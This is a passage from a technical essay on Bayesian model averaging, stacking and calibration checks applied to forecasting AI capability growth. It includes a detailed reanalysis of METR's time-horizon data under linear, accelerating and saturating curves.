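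Weights can also react too strongly to small revisions in the data. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes how the apparent importance of some predictors changed substantially when economists repeated two analyses of national growth rates with three versions of the same income dataset. A later analysis traced part of the problem to a very large fixed g, which magnifies small differences in fit. Letting the data inform g made the results much more stable. In three economic datasets, the data favoured values between about 15 and 50, whereas a standard rule gave values from 1,190 to 4,489. AI capability scores also change when researchers revise a test, so a forecaster who uses g-priors should avoid fixing g at a large value.

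### Prior probabilities for predictor sets

With three models it is easy to assign prior probabilities by hand. With many predictors, the forecaster needs a rule. A simple rule gives every predictor the same chance w of being in the model, independently of the others. A set with k of the K predictors then has the prior probability

P(M) = wᵏ (1 − w)^(K − k)

Choosing w = ½ makes all sets equally probable, which amounts to a strong belief that about half of the predictors matter. *On Model Prior Probabilities in Variable Selection* (Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi, 2026) gives the example of a million genes tested for a link to a disease. Equal probabilities imply a 95% chance, before any data, that between 499,000 and 501,000 of the genes are involved.

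Harold Jeffreys suggested giving each model size the same total probability and dividing it equally among the models of that size. This is equivalent to treating w as unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The choice greatly changed the results of a real study of 4,088 genes, which Berger and colleagues describe. Under the Jeffreys rule, one gene had a 97% probability of belonging in the model, and 97% of the genes had a probability below 0.5%. When all models started with equal probability, most genes stayed near 50%, so the results mostly reflected the starting assumption.

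The Jeffreys rule also has a weakness, because it gives the full set of predictors as much probability as the empty set. In a study of infant obesity with 47 possible predictors, the most probable model contained all 47, which contradicted what the researchers believed about the subject. Berger and colleagues propose several alternatives that favour smaller sets only mildly. One of them, the *half-p* prior, treats w as equally likely to take any value from 0 to slightly above a half (0.625 with four predictors). The table applies these rules to the 16 sets that four predictors can form.

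| Predictors in the set | Number of sets | Each set, equal probabilities | Each set, Jeffreys | Each set, half-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 31.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.3% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4 | 6.3% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 3.1% |

None of these columns suits AI capability without changes. The half-p prior gives almost a third of the probability to a model in which nothing predicts capability, even though scores have clearly risen over time. The forecaster can fix this by including release date in every set and applying the rule to the remaining predictors. Equal probabilities do little harm with only four predictors, but they become dangerous when a forecaster adds forty benchmark scores just because the data are available.

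A computer can fit all 16 models, or even a million. Economists who study growth sometimes have 100 possible predictors, which can be combined into about 10³⁰ models, so they use random search methods that mostly sample the more probable ones. No AI forecaster has enough data to need such methods yet.

### Near-duplicate models

Rules based only on the number of predictors don't account for two sets containing nearly the same information. Suppose the forecaster in the example adds a fourth model, which replaces release date with announcement date. For most AI systems the two dates nearly coincide, so the new model has the same BIC as A and makes the same forecast. With equal priors on all four models, B's weight falls from 0.335 to 0.208, and the chance of a score above 175 falls by more than a third, from 9.2% to 5.7%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing about AI.

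More data won't correct this, because both copies of A predict equally well and so each keeps its full share. George (2010) points out in *Dilution Priors* that a forecaster who adds enough near-copies of one predictor can push the probability of a model based on a different predictor arbitrarily close to zero, even if that model is the right one. The problem also arises outside regression. Hu (2026) warns in *Prior weight dilution in Bayesian model averaging for groundwater modeling* that equal priors can give too much weight to groundwater models with similar structures and bias the combined predictions.

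The simplest remedy is to group the models by hand, give each group an equal prior and divide that prior among the group's models. If the two copies of A share a prior of one third, the chance of a score above 175 returns to 9.2%. Economists have similarly given equal probability to competing theories of growth instead of to individual models. The hard part is deciding which models belong in the same group, and George suggests several ways to automate this.

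The forecaster can reduce the prior of any set whose own predictors overlap by multiplying it by the determinant of the predictors' correlation matrix, which is 1 when they are uncorrelated and approaches 0 as they become redundant. For two predictors with correlation r, the determinant is 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.95 cuts the prior to about a tenth of its original value. This is easy to compute, but it doesn't correct for overlap between models. A model based on date alone and another based on compute alone can be near-duplicates, but neither prior is reduced because each model has only one predictor.

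With Pimpale and colleagues' four predictors, equal priors gave one of four distinct models a probability of 56%. The determinant removes every set that contains both members of a duplicate pair (date and compute, or PC-1 and Elo), which leaves nine sets. Four of the nine still represent that model, so it gets 44% instead of the 25% it would get from an even split among the four models.

Another method measures the distance between every pair of models and makes each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from the others. Three equally distant models get one third each. If two of them become identical, they get a quarter each and the third gets a half, which is correct. With more models, the correction is incomplete. In the four-model example, if all the distinct models are equally far apart, the two copies of A get 40% between them instead of a third. With these priors, the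 chance of a score above 175 is 7.7%.

George's most thorough proposal replaces the capability scores with random numbers and finds which predictor set of a given size fits them best. After many repetitions, the share of times a set fits best becomes its prior probability among sets of that size. Near-duplicates split this probability between them. For example, if one predictor is unrelated to two others that nearly coincide, it fits best about half of the time and the other two about a quarter each. The method requires comparing every set, which takes a lot of computation for large problems but very little for 16 sets.

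There is little evidence that these corrections improve forecasts. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* cites a comparison on growth data in which a uniform prior and a prior of this last type predicted about equally well, though they disagreed strongly about which predictors mattered. George also cautions against using such priors to compare just two models, since the evidence for one over the other shouldn't depend on which other models are on the list. For averaging, the correction still seems worth making, because the example shows that an arbitrary duplicate can change a tail probability substantially. *Forecast combinations* notes that combining forecasts built from largely the same information is unlikely to make them more accurate, so there is little to gain from including duplicates.

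### How probable it is that a predictor belongs

The *posterior inclusion probability* of a predictor is the sum of the posterior weights of all the models that contain it. Release date appears in A and B, so its inclusion probability is 0.610 + 0.335 = 0.945. Training compute appears only in C, so its inclusion probability is 0.055. These values are hard to interpret without the prior inclusion probabilities, which were two thirds for release date, because it is in two of the three models, and one third for training compute.

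An inclusion probability measures how likely a predictor is to belong in the model, not how large its effect is. Hoeting and colleagues, for example, ask whether wrist circumference helps to predict body fat once the other measurements are known. They report a 38% probability that the effect is zero or very small, and a curve showing how large it is likely to be otherwise. A forecaster needs both, because a predictor that almost certainly belongs in the model may still barely change the forecast.

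Overlapping predictors make inclusion probabilities misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the posterior weights are 0.45 for the model with date alone, 0.40 for compute alone, 0.10 for both and 0.05 for neither. Date then has an inclusion probability of 0.55 and compute has 0.50, so each looks doubtful, even though the probability that at least one belongs in the model is 0.95.

The forecaster can check whether two predictors are substitutes by dividing the probability that both belong in the model by the probability that exactly one does. Here the ratio is 0.10/0.85, or 0.12. A ratio far below 1 suggests that the predictors are substitutes, and a ratio above 1 suggests that each adds information the other lacks. When two predictors are substitutes, low inclusion probabilities don't justify dropping either one.

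### When no candidate model is true

The formula for the posterior weights assumes that one of the candidate models generated the data, which statisticians call the *M-closed* case. A's weight of 0.610 is therefore the probability that A is the true model, given that one of A, B and C is. In the *M-open* case, none of the candidates is the true model. AI progress depends on investment, chips, research ideas and the choice of benchmarks, so nobody expects a line through release dates to be literally true.

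As data accumulate in the M-open case, the weight generally concentrates on the candidate closest to the truth, if one is closer than the rest. The closest candidate is the one that gives the observed data the highest average log probability. *Additive Bayesian variable selection under censoring and misspecification* (2019) proves a result of this kind for models of survival times, where the weight of the best available model tends to 1 even though that model is wrong.

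The weights can converge quickly on one model. If a model's log-probability for each new score is on average 0.1 higher than its rival's, the odds in its favour are about 12 to 1 after 25 systems and 22,000 to 1 after 100. By then BMA has in effect selected a single model, and the forecast includes little model uncertainty. The selected model is only the closest of the candidates over the period with data.

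Defenders of BMA think it can still be useful despite this. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* recommends treating the prior as a belief about which models are useful stand-ins for the truth. It also cites the argument that a mixture can approximate patterns that no single candidate can produce. Both points are reasonable as long as several models keep substantial weight.

A more troubling case arises when two models are about equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two models of a coin, one with a 0.2 probability of heads and one with 0.8, when the true probability is neither. Suppose the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the second model by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 26 heads and 24 tails, the odds are 16 to 1, which gives the second model a weight of 94%. After 28 heads and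 22 tails, they are 4,096 to 1. Unless the 50 tosses split evenly, which happens 11% of the time, one of these equally bad models gets at least 94% of the weight.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same behaviour in published research. In one case, they examined nine variants of a well-known model of the economy, one of which had a posterior weight of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and recalculated the weights. A single variant exceeded 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but which one did so varied among five of the nine. In a study of how brain regions interact during listening, the original analysis gave a probability of nearly 1 that sound entered the network through one particular region. Some resamples gave an equally high probability to a different region.

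They then derived how much the log of the odds between two linear models varies from sample to sample, assuming that both models use the same known noise variance:

variance of log odds = rD + r²F/2

Here r is the true noise variance divided by the variance the models assume. D is the squared distance between the two models' best approximations to the truth, summed over the data points and divided by the assumed noise variance. F measures the flexibility the models don't share. So the weights tend to be overconfident when the models describe the data in very different ways, when each has many coefficients the other lacks, or when both underestimate the noise.

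Suppose that the two models' approximations differ by one noise standard deviation for each of 25 AI systems. D is then 25, and the log odds have a standard deviation of at least 5. A typical chance fluctuation would multiply or divide the odds by about 150. Chance has much less effect on the odds between a line and a gentle bend, because the two nearly coincide over the past data and share most of their coefficients. For this reason, Oelrich and colleagues expect predictor-set averaging to be safer than comparing a few very different models. However, the data also provide less evidence about which of two similar models is right, so the forecast relies more on the priors.

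Underestimating the noise is probably the greater danger with AI data. If the models assume half the true noise standard deviation, r is 4 and the standard deviation of the log odds becomes four times as large. Treating related systems as independent has a similar effect. Five systems from one developer may share a training recipe and all lie above the line for the same reason, but BIC counts them as five separate pieces of evidence.

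A forecaster can check for this by resampling whole families of AI systems, recalculating the weights each time and reporting how much they change. If B's weight ranges from 0.05 to 0.9, the 9.2% in the example deserves little trust as a precise figure. Resampling reveals the instability but doesn't determine which weights to use instead. For the fair coin, giving each model half the weight gives the correct probability for the next toss, but BMA gives that split only when the numbers of heads and tails are equal. Stacking searches directly for the combination of models that predicts best.

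## Weights from predictive performance, and a test on METR's time horizons

BMA's posterior weights depend on the priors and are hard to interpret when none of the candidate models is true. A forecaster can instead weight each model by how well it predicts AI systems not used to fit it.

### Scoring predictions of left-out data

Leave-one-out cross-validation removes one data point, fits the model to all the others, and records the probability density that the fitted model gives to the removed value. After doing this for every point, the forecaster adds up the logarithms:

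ELPD-LOO of model j = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mⱼ)

Here y₋ᵢ means all the data except yᵢ. ELPD stands for expected log pointwise predictive density. The sum estimates how well the model would predict a new dataset of the same size, and higher is better. A model that gives every removed value twice the density as another model scores 0.69 higher per data point.

ELPD-LOO depends much less on the priors than the marginal likelihood does, because it predicts each value from all n − 1 others, while the marginal likelihood predicts each value from only the earlier ones.

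There are two common ways to turn the scores into weights. *Pseudo-BMA* makes each weight proportional to exp(ELPD-LOO). *Stacking* looks for the weights that give the best combined predictions:

maximise Σᵢ log(Σⱼ wⱼ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mⱼ)), with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models predict the scores of 25 AI systems. Model A gives a density of 0.10 to each of 15 scores and 0.04 to each of the other 10. Model B gives 0.04 to each of the first 15 and 0.10 to each of the other 10.

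| Rule | Weight on A | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | −66.7 |
| B alone | 0% | −71.3 |
| Pseudo-BMA | 99% | −66.7 |
| Stacking | 73% | −66.0 |
| Equal weights | 50% | −66.5 |

A's total is 4.6 higher than B's, and exp(4.6) is about 98, so pseudo-BMA puts nearly all the weight on A. Stacking keeps a quarter of the weight on B because B does well on the systems that A predicts badly, and even equal weights predict better than A alone.

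In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) recommend stacking when none of the candidate models is true. In one of their simulations, 15 predictors drove the outcome but each candidate model used only one. Stacking predicted best of the seven methods they compared, including BMA and selecting a single model. When they added copies of one model to the list, BMA moved weight to the copies and predicted worse, while the stacked forecast did not change. A forecaster who stacks therefore doesn't need to adjust prior probabilities for near-identical predictor sets.

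However, Yao and colleagues found that leave-one-out scores were poor estimates of true predictive accuracy when there were fewer than five data points per parameter. By that rule of thumb, the method needs data from at least 20 AI systems for a growth curve with four parameters.

### How much a difference in scores is worth

Pseudo-BMA treats A's lead of 4.6 as an exact figure, although it comes from only 25 systems. The forecaster can estimate its standard error from the differences between the two models on each system:

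SE = √( n/(n − 1) × Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)² )

Here dᵢ is A's log density for system i minus B's, and d̄ is the average of these differences. In the example, dᵢ is +0.92 for 15 systems and −0.92 for 10, which gives a standard error of 4.6, as large as the lead. If the error in the lead is roughly normal, the probability that A really predicts better is 84%, well below the 99% weight.

*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) gives another example, in which two models' scores differ by 10.2, with a standard error of 5.1. The exponential rule would turn that difference into odds of about 27,000 to 1, whereas a lead of two standard errors corresponds to a probability of about 98%, or odds of about 43 to 1. The paper also warns against using these scores to choose one model from many, because the top score will partly reflect luck. That warning applies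 strongly to a choice among 1,024 predictor sets.

Yao and colleagues correct pseudo-BMA by randomly reweighting the data points many times, recalculating the model weights each time, and averaging the results. In the invented example, this lowers A's weight from 99% to about 83%. They found that the corrected version predicted better than plain pseudo-BMA but worse than stacking.

Even the standard error is often too small. Each data point is used to predict all the others, so the terms in the sum aren't independent. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, identify three cases in which the standard error becomes unreliable: the models make similar predictions, the data contain outliers that neither model fits, or there are few data points. Forecasts of AI capability can easily involve all three.

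Sivula and colleagues point out that when two models make similar predictions, their predictive performance differs little. That is reassuring only if future data will resemble past data, and with growth curves that assumption is in doubt.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In many economic applications, a plain average of forecasts has done better than a combination with carefully estimated weights. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* describes Smith and Wallis's explanation that estimating the weights adds error, which can outweigh the benefit if the best weights are close to equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that the estimated weights can be further from the best ones than equal weights are.

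The 25 invented systems show how this happens. Equal weights scored half a unit below stacking, but the stacking weight was fitted to those same 25 systems. Suppose that 73% is the best weight for A. In a new sample of 25, the number of systems that favour A would typically differ from 15 by two or three. Stacking would give A 55% if 13 systems favoured it, and 92% if 17 did. Applied to another 25 systems, these mistaken weights would score roughly half a unit below the best weight on average, about the same as equal weights. With 100 systems in each sample, equal weights would lose 2 units and stacking still only about half a unit, so estimating the weights would be worthwhile.

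Even the best weights often improve only slightly on equal ones. *Forecast combinations* cites work by Elliott that puts limits on this gain, and the limits are often too low to make up for the estimation error. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds that two sets of weights must be surprisingly far apart before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully, because uncertainty in the models can swamp the effect of the weights. Also, if the process being forecast changes, weights that suited one period may not suit the next.

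Most of this research measures average accuracy, often by the squared error of a point forecast. It shows less about the probability of a jump, which can depend almost entirely on one model's weight. Moving that weight from 10% to 50% can greatly change that probability, even if both weights predict ordinary years equally well.

Equal weights also give a full share to every model on the list, however badly it predicts, so the forecaster should remove hopeless models and group near-duplicates before averaging.

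### The METR reanalysis

*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares several growth curves on METR's time-horizon data. METR first estimates each AI system's horizon and then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The post does both in one model, taken from item response theory, which test designers use to score exams whose questions vary in difficulty:

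P(system i completes task j) = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

θᵢ is the system's ability, bⱼ is the task's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Two further equations link ability to release date and difficulty to human working time:

θᵢ = f(release date of i) + random deviation

bⱼ = c + d × log(human time for j) + random deviation

The random deviation in difficulty is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI systems as a typical task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor is about 23. METR's curve treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task difficulty from AI systems' results on several benchmarks, also finds that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, which supports the third equation. *BRIDGE* estimates that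 the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, which is slower than the 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) from the straight-line version in the post.

The post tries four curves for f. The first is a straight line in ability, which means exponential growth in the horizon because difficulty rises with the logarithm of time. The quadratic allows growth to accelerate. The power law can accelerate or slow down, and it fits the data better when it accelerates. The saturating curve is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. The post fits all four to results from version 1.1 of METR's task suite, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The table gives the forecast dates for 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets.

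| Curve | Parameters | 1-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power-law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

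The 125-year level comes from discussions of the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, and no test could check it directly. *Time horizon limitations* (METR, 2026) points out that all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months requires collaboration. It concludes that the tasks give no right answer to whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a human's job independently or would need a manager's feedback.

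The post's "month" seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, not the roughly 167 hours a person works in a month. A METR researcher read the 80% horizon of the last system on the post's chart as about 110 minutes. If that horizon doubles every 4.3 months from late 2025, it reaches roughly 800 to 1,000 hours by February 2029, when the post's straight line reaches one month at 80% success. If the post does mean a calendar month, the line reaches a 50% horizon of 167 hours around December 2027, about nine months earlier than the table shows.

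### What a difference of six supports

The four curves have ELPD-LOO scores within about 6 points of each other. Since exp(6) is about 400, pseudo-BMA would give the best curve roughly 400 times the weight of the worst. Yet all four predict success and failure equally well as measured by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Every curve has a Brier score of 0.067.

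How convincing a 6-point difference is depends on its standard error. It would be good evidence if the standard error were 2, and weak evidence if it were 6. A footnote in the post lists a standard error beside each score, but the numbers are missing from text copies of the page. The format suggests that they are the standard errors of each curve's own score. If so, they wouldn't be enough to judge the difference, which requires the standard error of the paired differences, as in the example with A and B.

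Adding METR's older results lowered the largest difference to about 3 points, or a ratio of 20 to 1, which is further evidence that the 400 to 1 ratio is fragile.

The scores may not test the growth curves well. If each left-out point is one system's result on one task, that system's results on all the other tasks remain in the fit and largely determine the estimate of its ability, so the curve f has little influence on the prediction. A better test for forecasting would remove every result for the newest systems and predict those results from older systems alone.

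The author acknowledges further weaknesses. AI coding tools chose the priors, and the post doesn't test how much the priors affect the results. The post's intervals are too narrow because the model treats uncertain human completion times as exact. The author also fitted a fifth curve, in which the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimated range for that date hardly differed from the prior, so the data contain almost no information about it.

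METR researchers replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The author then fitted the longer record and found that the overall results hardly changed, although a single smooth curve fitted a visible bend in the data poorly.

The replies also corrected a claim about 80% horizons, which can be defined in two ways. The first uses a task of average difficulty for its length. The second uses a random task of that length, so unusually hard tasks lower the horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the straight-line model gives about 21 minutes by the first definition and 0.8 minutes by the second, while METR had published 15 minutes. The post said METR used the first definition and overstated the practical horizon roughly tenfold. METR researchers replied that their method is closer to the second, and the author accepted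 that the original description was wrong. A statistician who works with METR used the second definition in a separate model and got results about twice METR's for recent systems, so the size of any error remains unclear.

### From an average date to a probability by a date

Since so little separates the curves, equal weights are a reasonable starting point. For the three curves that keep rising, the average date is March 2028 for a one-month horizon and December 2030 for a 125-year horizon. Requiring 80% success on a random task of that length moves the averages to October 2029 and June 2032, about a year and a half later.

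The average date doesn't show how much the curves' dates differ. If each interval is roughly normal, differences between the curves account for nearly half of the variance in the one-month date and about 60% of the variance in the 125-year date. The combined standard deviation for the 125-year date is about 17 months, compared with 7 months for the straight line alone.

Adding the saturating curve makes the average date meaningless, because a curve that never reaches a level has no date to average. Averaging only the cases that do reach it would assume that progress continues, and whether it does is a large part of the question.

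The forecaster should instead calculate the probability that the horizon reaches the level by a chosen date T:

P(reached by T) = Σⱼ wⱼ Pⱼ(reached by T)

A curve that never reaches the level contributes zero. The table approximates the published intervals with normal distributions and sets the saturating curve's contribution to exactly zero.

| Event | Linear | Quadratic | Power-law | Average of these three | Average with saturating curve |
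|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-month horizon by end of 2027 | 1% | 62% | 46% | 36% | 27% |
| 1-month horizon by end of 2028 | 84% | over 99% | 99% | 94% | 71% |
| 125-year horizon by end of 2030 | under 1% | 87% | 70% | 52% | 39% |
| 125-year horizon by end of 2032 | 78% | over 99% | 99% | 92% | 69% |

With four equal weights, the probability cannot exceed 75% at any date. The median still exists because the curves that reach the level have more than half of the weight. Adding the saturating curve moves the median from March to June 2028 for a one-month horizon, and from late 2030 to late 2031 for a 125-year horizon.

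People who know these data well disagree about the weights. Hilton argues in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* that it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% on a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. If a forecaster gives 95% to the straight line and splits the remaining 5% between the quadratic and the power law, the chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 falls from 52% to about 4%. METR sees a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, but says there is little data on how strong the effect will be. The choice of weights matters more here than anything in the fits themselves, so a forecaster should publish results under several sets of weights.

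### A bent line and an S-curve

A data science student who commented on the reanalysis fitted a line with one bend and used stacking to weight it against a straight line. The bend fell in early 2024, when the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14. The bent line received 64% of the weight, but the student noted that the two lines fitted almost equally well and said the result favored the bent line only slightly.

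A stacking weight isn't the probability that a model is true. When two models give almost the same predictions, nearly any split of the weight between them scores about equally well, and small changes in the data can change the best split a lot. The slope ratio (the pace after the bend divided by the pace before it) is surprisingly large, at about 7.7. Epoch AI's estimate of the 2024 acceleration in its capability index implies a ratio of 1.9. The ratios need not match because the two scales differ, but the gap is a reason for caution.

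Leave-one-out scores can separate models when the data are more informative. The student also compared three distributions for how much people's times vary on the same task. Their scores were −1,097.5, −1,164.9 and −1,219.3. The best was 67 points ahead of the next, while the gap between the growth curves was about 6.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's record supports a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to the 50% horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max:

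h = γσ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂)

Here γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve is halfway to the ceiling. Ge and colleagues estimated that this point had already passed, on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had placed it far in the future. The curve's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, so the typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes.

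Applying BIC to those two errors, assuming normal errors of constant size in minutes, would give odds of about 40 million to 1 in favour of the S-curve. Those odds are badly misleading, partly because Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon. When error is measured in minutes, the result depends almost entirely on the last few systems. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and both errors come from the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the comparison unfair. They offer the S-curve as a plausible alternative, not as a rigorous forecast.

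Their second model explains why progress might look exponential and then stop. It multiplies the capability of the underlying language model by a factor for reasoning:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own S-curve, with an inflection point in November 2024 for base capability and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves spaced evenly in time first grows exponentially, keeps growing rapidly as one component after another levels off, and flattens after the last one does. Past exponential growth is therefore compatible with a series of technologies that each reach a limit, and the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough arrives. The proof assumes that the components multiply, which Ge and colleagues say still needs substantial work to validate.

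### What later measurements show

The single S-curve's forecast soon proved too low. The curve's ceiling is twice its height in June 2025. Ho and colleagues' capability scores imply a horizon of about three hours for GPT-5, which came out two months later, so the ceiling should be below six hours. By April 2026 the highest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours. METR had changed its task suite, but the change is too small to explain the gap. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* makes the same criticism and charts the paper's curve against the next AI system released. It compares the paper with official forecasts that wrongly predicted, year after year, that solar power was about to level off.

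The two-part model is harder to reject. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so earlier measurements can't distinguish between them. But both forecasts were too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50-minute time horizon in February 2025, and doubling that every seven months gives only about 3.3 hours in April 2026.

The reanalysis did better. If it counts a month as 730 hours, its straight line gives a time horizon of about 7 hours in April 2026. The measured 17 hours is more than one doubling above that, which favours the accelerating curves and the bent line. This is only modest evidence, because the best system at any given time should lie above a trend fitted to all systems, and one high result isn't enough to distinguish a bend in 2024 from steady acceleration.

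METR's tests can't settle this question soon either. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task suite as nearly saturated, shortly after adding results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. METR finds that its estimates become more sensitive to analysis choices as the suite saturates. One correction lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less, which alters the shape of the curve as well as its height.

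The saturating curve still needs some weight, because growth has to slow eventually. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests a default for people who have no detailed understanding of a trend: expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend has run for t years, the chance that it changes within the next s years is then

P(change within s years) = s ÷ (t + s)

Counting from 2019, the trend has lasted seven years, and the formula gives a 22% chance that it will change within the next two. But if the pace changed in April 2024, as Epoch AI estimates, the present trend had lasted only two years by spring 2026, and the chance is 50%. The change could be a slowdown or another acceleration, so only part of that probability should go to the saturating curve.

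## Checking and correcting calibration

Changing the weights on METR's growth curves can move the forecast probability of a 125-year time horizon by the end of 2030 from 52% to about 4%. The forecaster can't tell from the fits which figure to trust, and so has to compare earlier forecast probabilities with what happened.

### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

The simplest check is to count how many of a forecaster's prediction intervals contain the outcome. Over many forecasts, about 90% of the 90% intervals should. In the invented example with models A, B and C, A forecasts a score of 165 with a standard deviation of 3, so its 90% interval runs from 160 to 170. The weighted combination of all three models has a 90% interval from 160 to 177. If the best system scores 172, the combined interval contains the score but A's doesn't.

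Counting hits ignores where in the forecast each outcome fell. The *probability integral transform* (PIT) keeps that information. It is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome:

PIT = F(y)

The probability integral transform (PIT) is F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution and y is the outcome. For a score of 172, the PIT is 0.83 under the combined forecast and 0.99 under A alone. Over many calibrated forecasts, the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) explain in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a U-shaped histogram means the intervals are too narrow on average, because too many outcomes land in the tails. A hump in the middle means the intervals are too wide. The variance of the PIT values gives the same information in one number. It is 1/12 for an even spread, higher if the forecasts are too narrow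 and lower if they are too wide. If the values cluster near 1, the forecasts are regularly too low.

For events that either happen or don't, forecasters mostly use two scores:

Brier score = (p − x)²

logarithmic score = log(probability given to what happened)

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A good forecaster has a low average Brier score and an average logarithmic score close to zero. Both scores are *proper*, which means forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes a jump has a 20% chance expects a Brier score of 0.16 from stating 20%, 0.17 from stating 10% and 0.25 from stating 50%.

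The Brier and logarithmic scores treat rare events very differently. Suppose a jump happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another gave it 0.04%. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −7.8. The logarithmic score is therefore the better test of a warning system, although a single forecast of exactly zero brings a forecaster's average score to minus infinity if the event happens.

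A planner who cares only about the upper end of the forecast can score it separately with the quantile loss, which Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) describe in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*. For a 95th percentile, the penalty is 0.95 for each point by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each point by which it falls below. If the outcome is 172, the penalty is about 2 for A's 95th percentile of 170 and about 0.3 for the combined forecast's 177.

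### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast can be calibrated and still be of little use. In an example from Gneiting and Ranjan, the outcome is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1, and μ varies from case to case, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows μ each time and forecasts a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. Another knows only how μ is distributed and always forecasts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first forecaster's 90% intervals are 3.3 units wide and the second's are 4.7.

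*Sharpness* is how concentrated a forecast is, and *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) measures it by the length of the prediction intervals. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration depends on both the forecast and the outcomes. Forecasters usually aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated. Proper scores measure both qualities. In the example, the forecaster who knows μ has an average logarithmic score 0.35 higher per outcome, though counting how many outcomes fall inside the prediction intervals couldn't distinguish the two forecasters.

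The PIT histogram can also be even because a forecaster's errors cancel out. Gneiting and Ranjan's "unfocused" forecaster mixes the right distribution with a copy shifted up or down by one unit at random, and its PIT values are still evenly spread. Someone whose forecasts of AI progress are too high in quiet years and too low in years with a jump could also produce an even histogram.

### Why averaging widens a forecast, sometimes too much

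If B is the right model, A's 90% interval contains the outcome only 33% of the time. The combined interval contains it 84% of the time if B is right, 96% if A is right and 55% if C is right. Averaging these figures, weighted by the models' posterior probabilities, gives 90%. The combined interval therefore protects a forecaster who would otherwise have picked A, and its average coverage is correct if the posterior probabilities are correct. Those probabilities can be badly overconfident when no candidate model is true, in which case 90% average coverage is no longer guaranteed.

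A, B and C can't all be calibrated, because they make incompatible forecasts from the same information. But two forecasts that use different information can both be calibrated, and averaging them makes the result too wide. As an invented example, suppose a score differs from its usual level by the sum of three independent amounts, each with a variance of 1. One forecaster learns the first amount from data on training compute, another learns the second from early benchmark results, and nobody can know the third. Each forecast correctly has a variance of 2, from the two amounts that forecaster doesn't know.

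An equal-weight average of their two distributions has a mean halfway between their forecasts. Its variance averages 2.5, of which 2 comes from the individual distributions and 0.5 from the disagreement between them. But the halfway point is a better forecast than either alone, and its errors have a variance of only 1.5. The averaged distribution is therefore too wide, and its 90% intervals would contain the outcome about 96% of the time, even though each forecaster's own 90% intervals contain it 90% of the time.

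The same thing happens with any number of calibrated forecasts. If V is their average variance and D is the average disagreement between their means, then

stated variance = V + D

actual error variance = V − D
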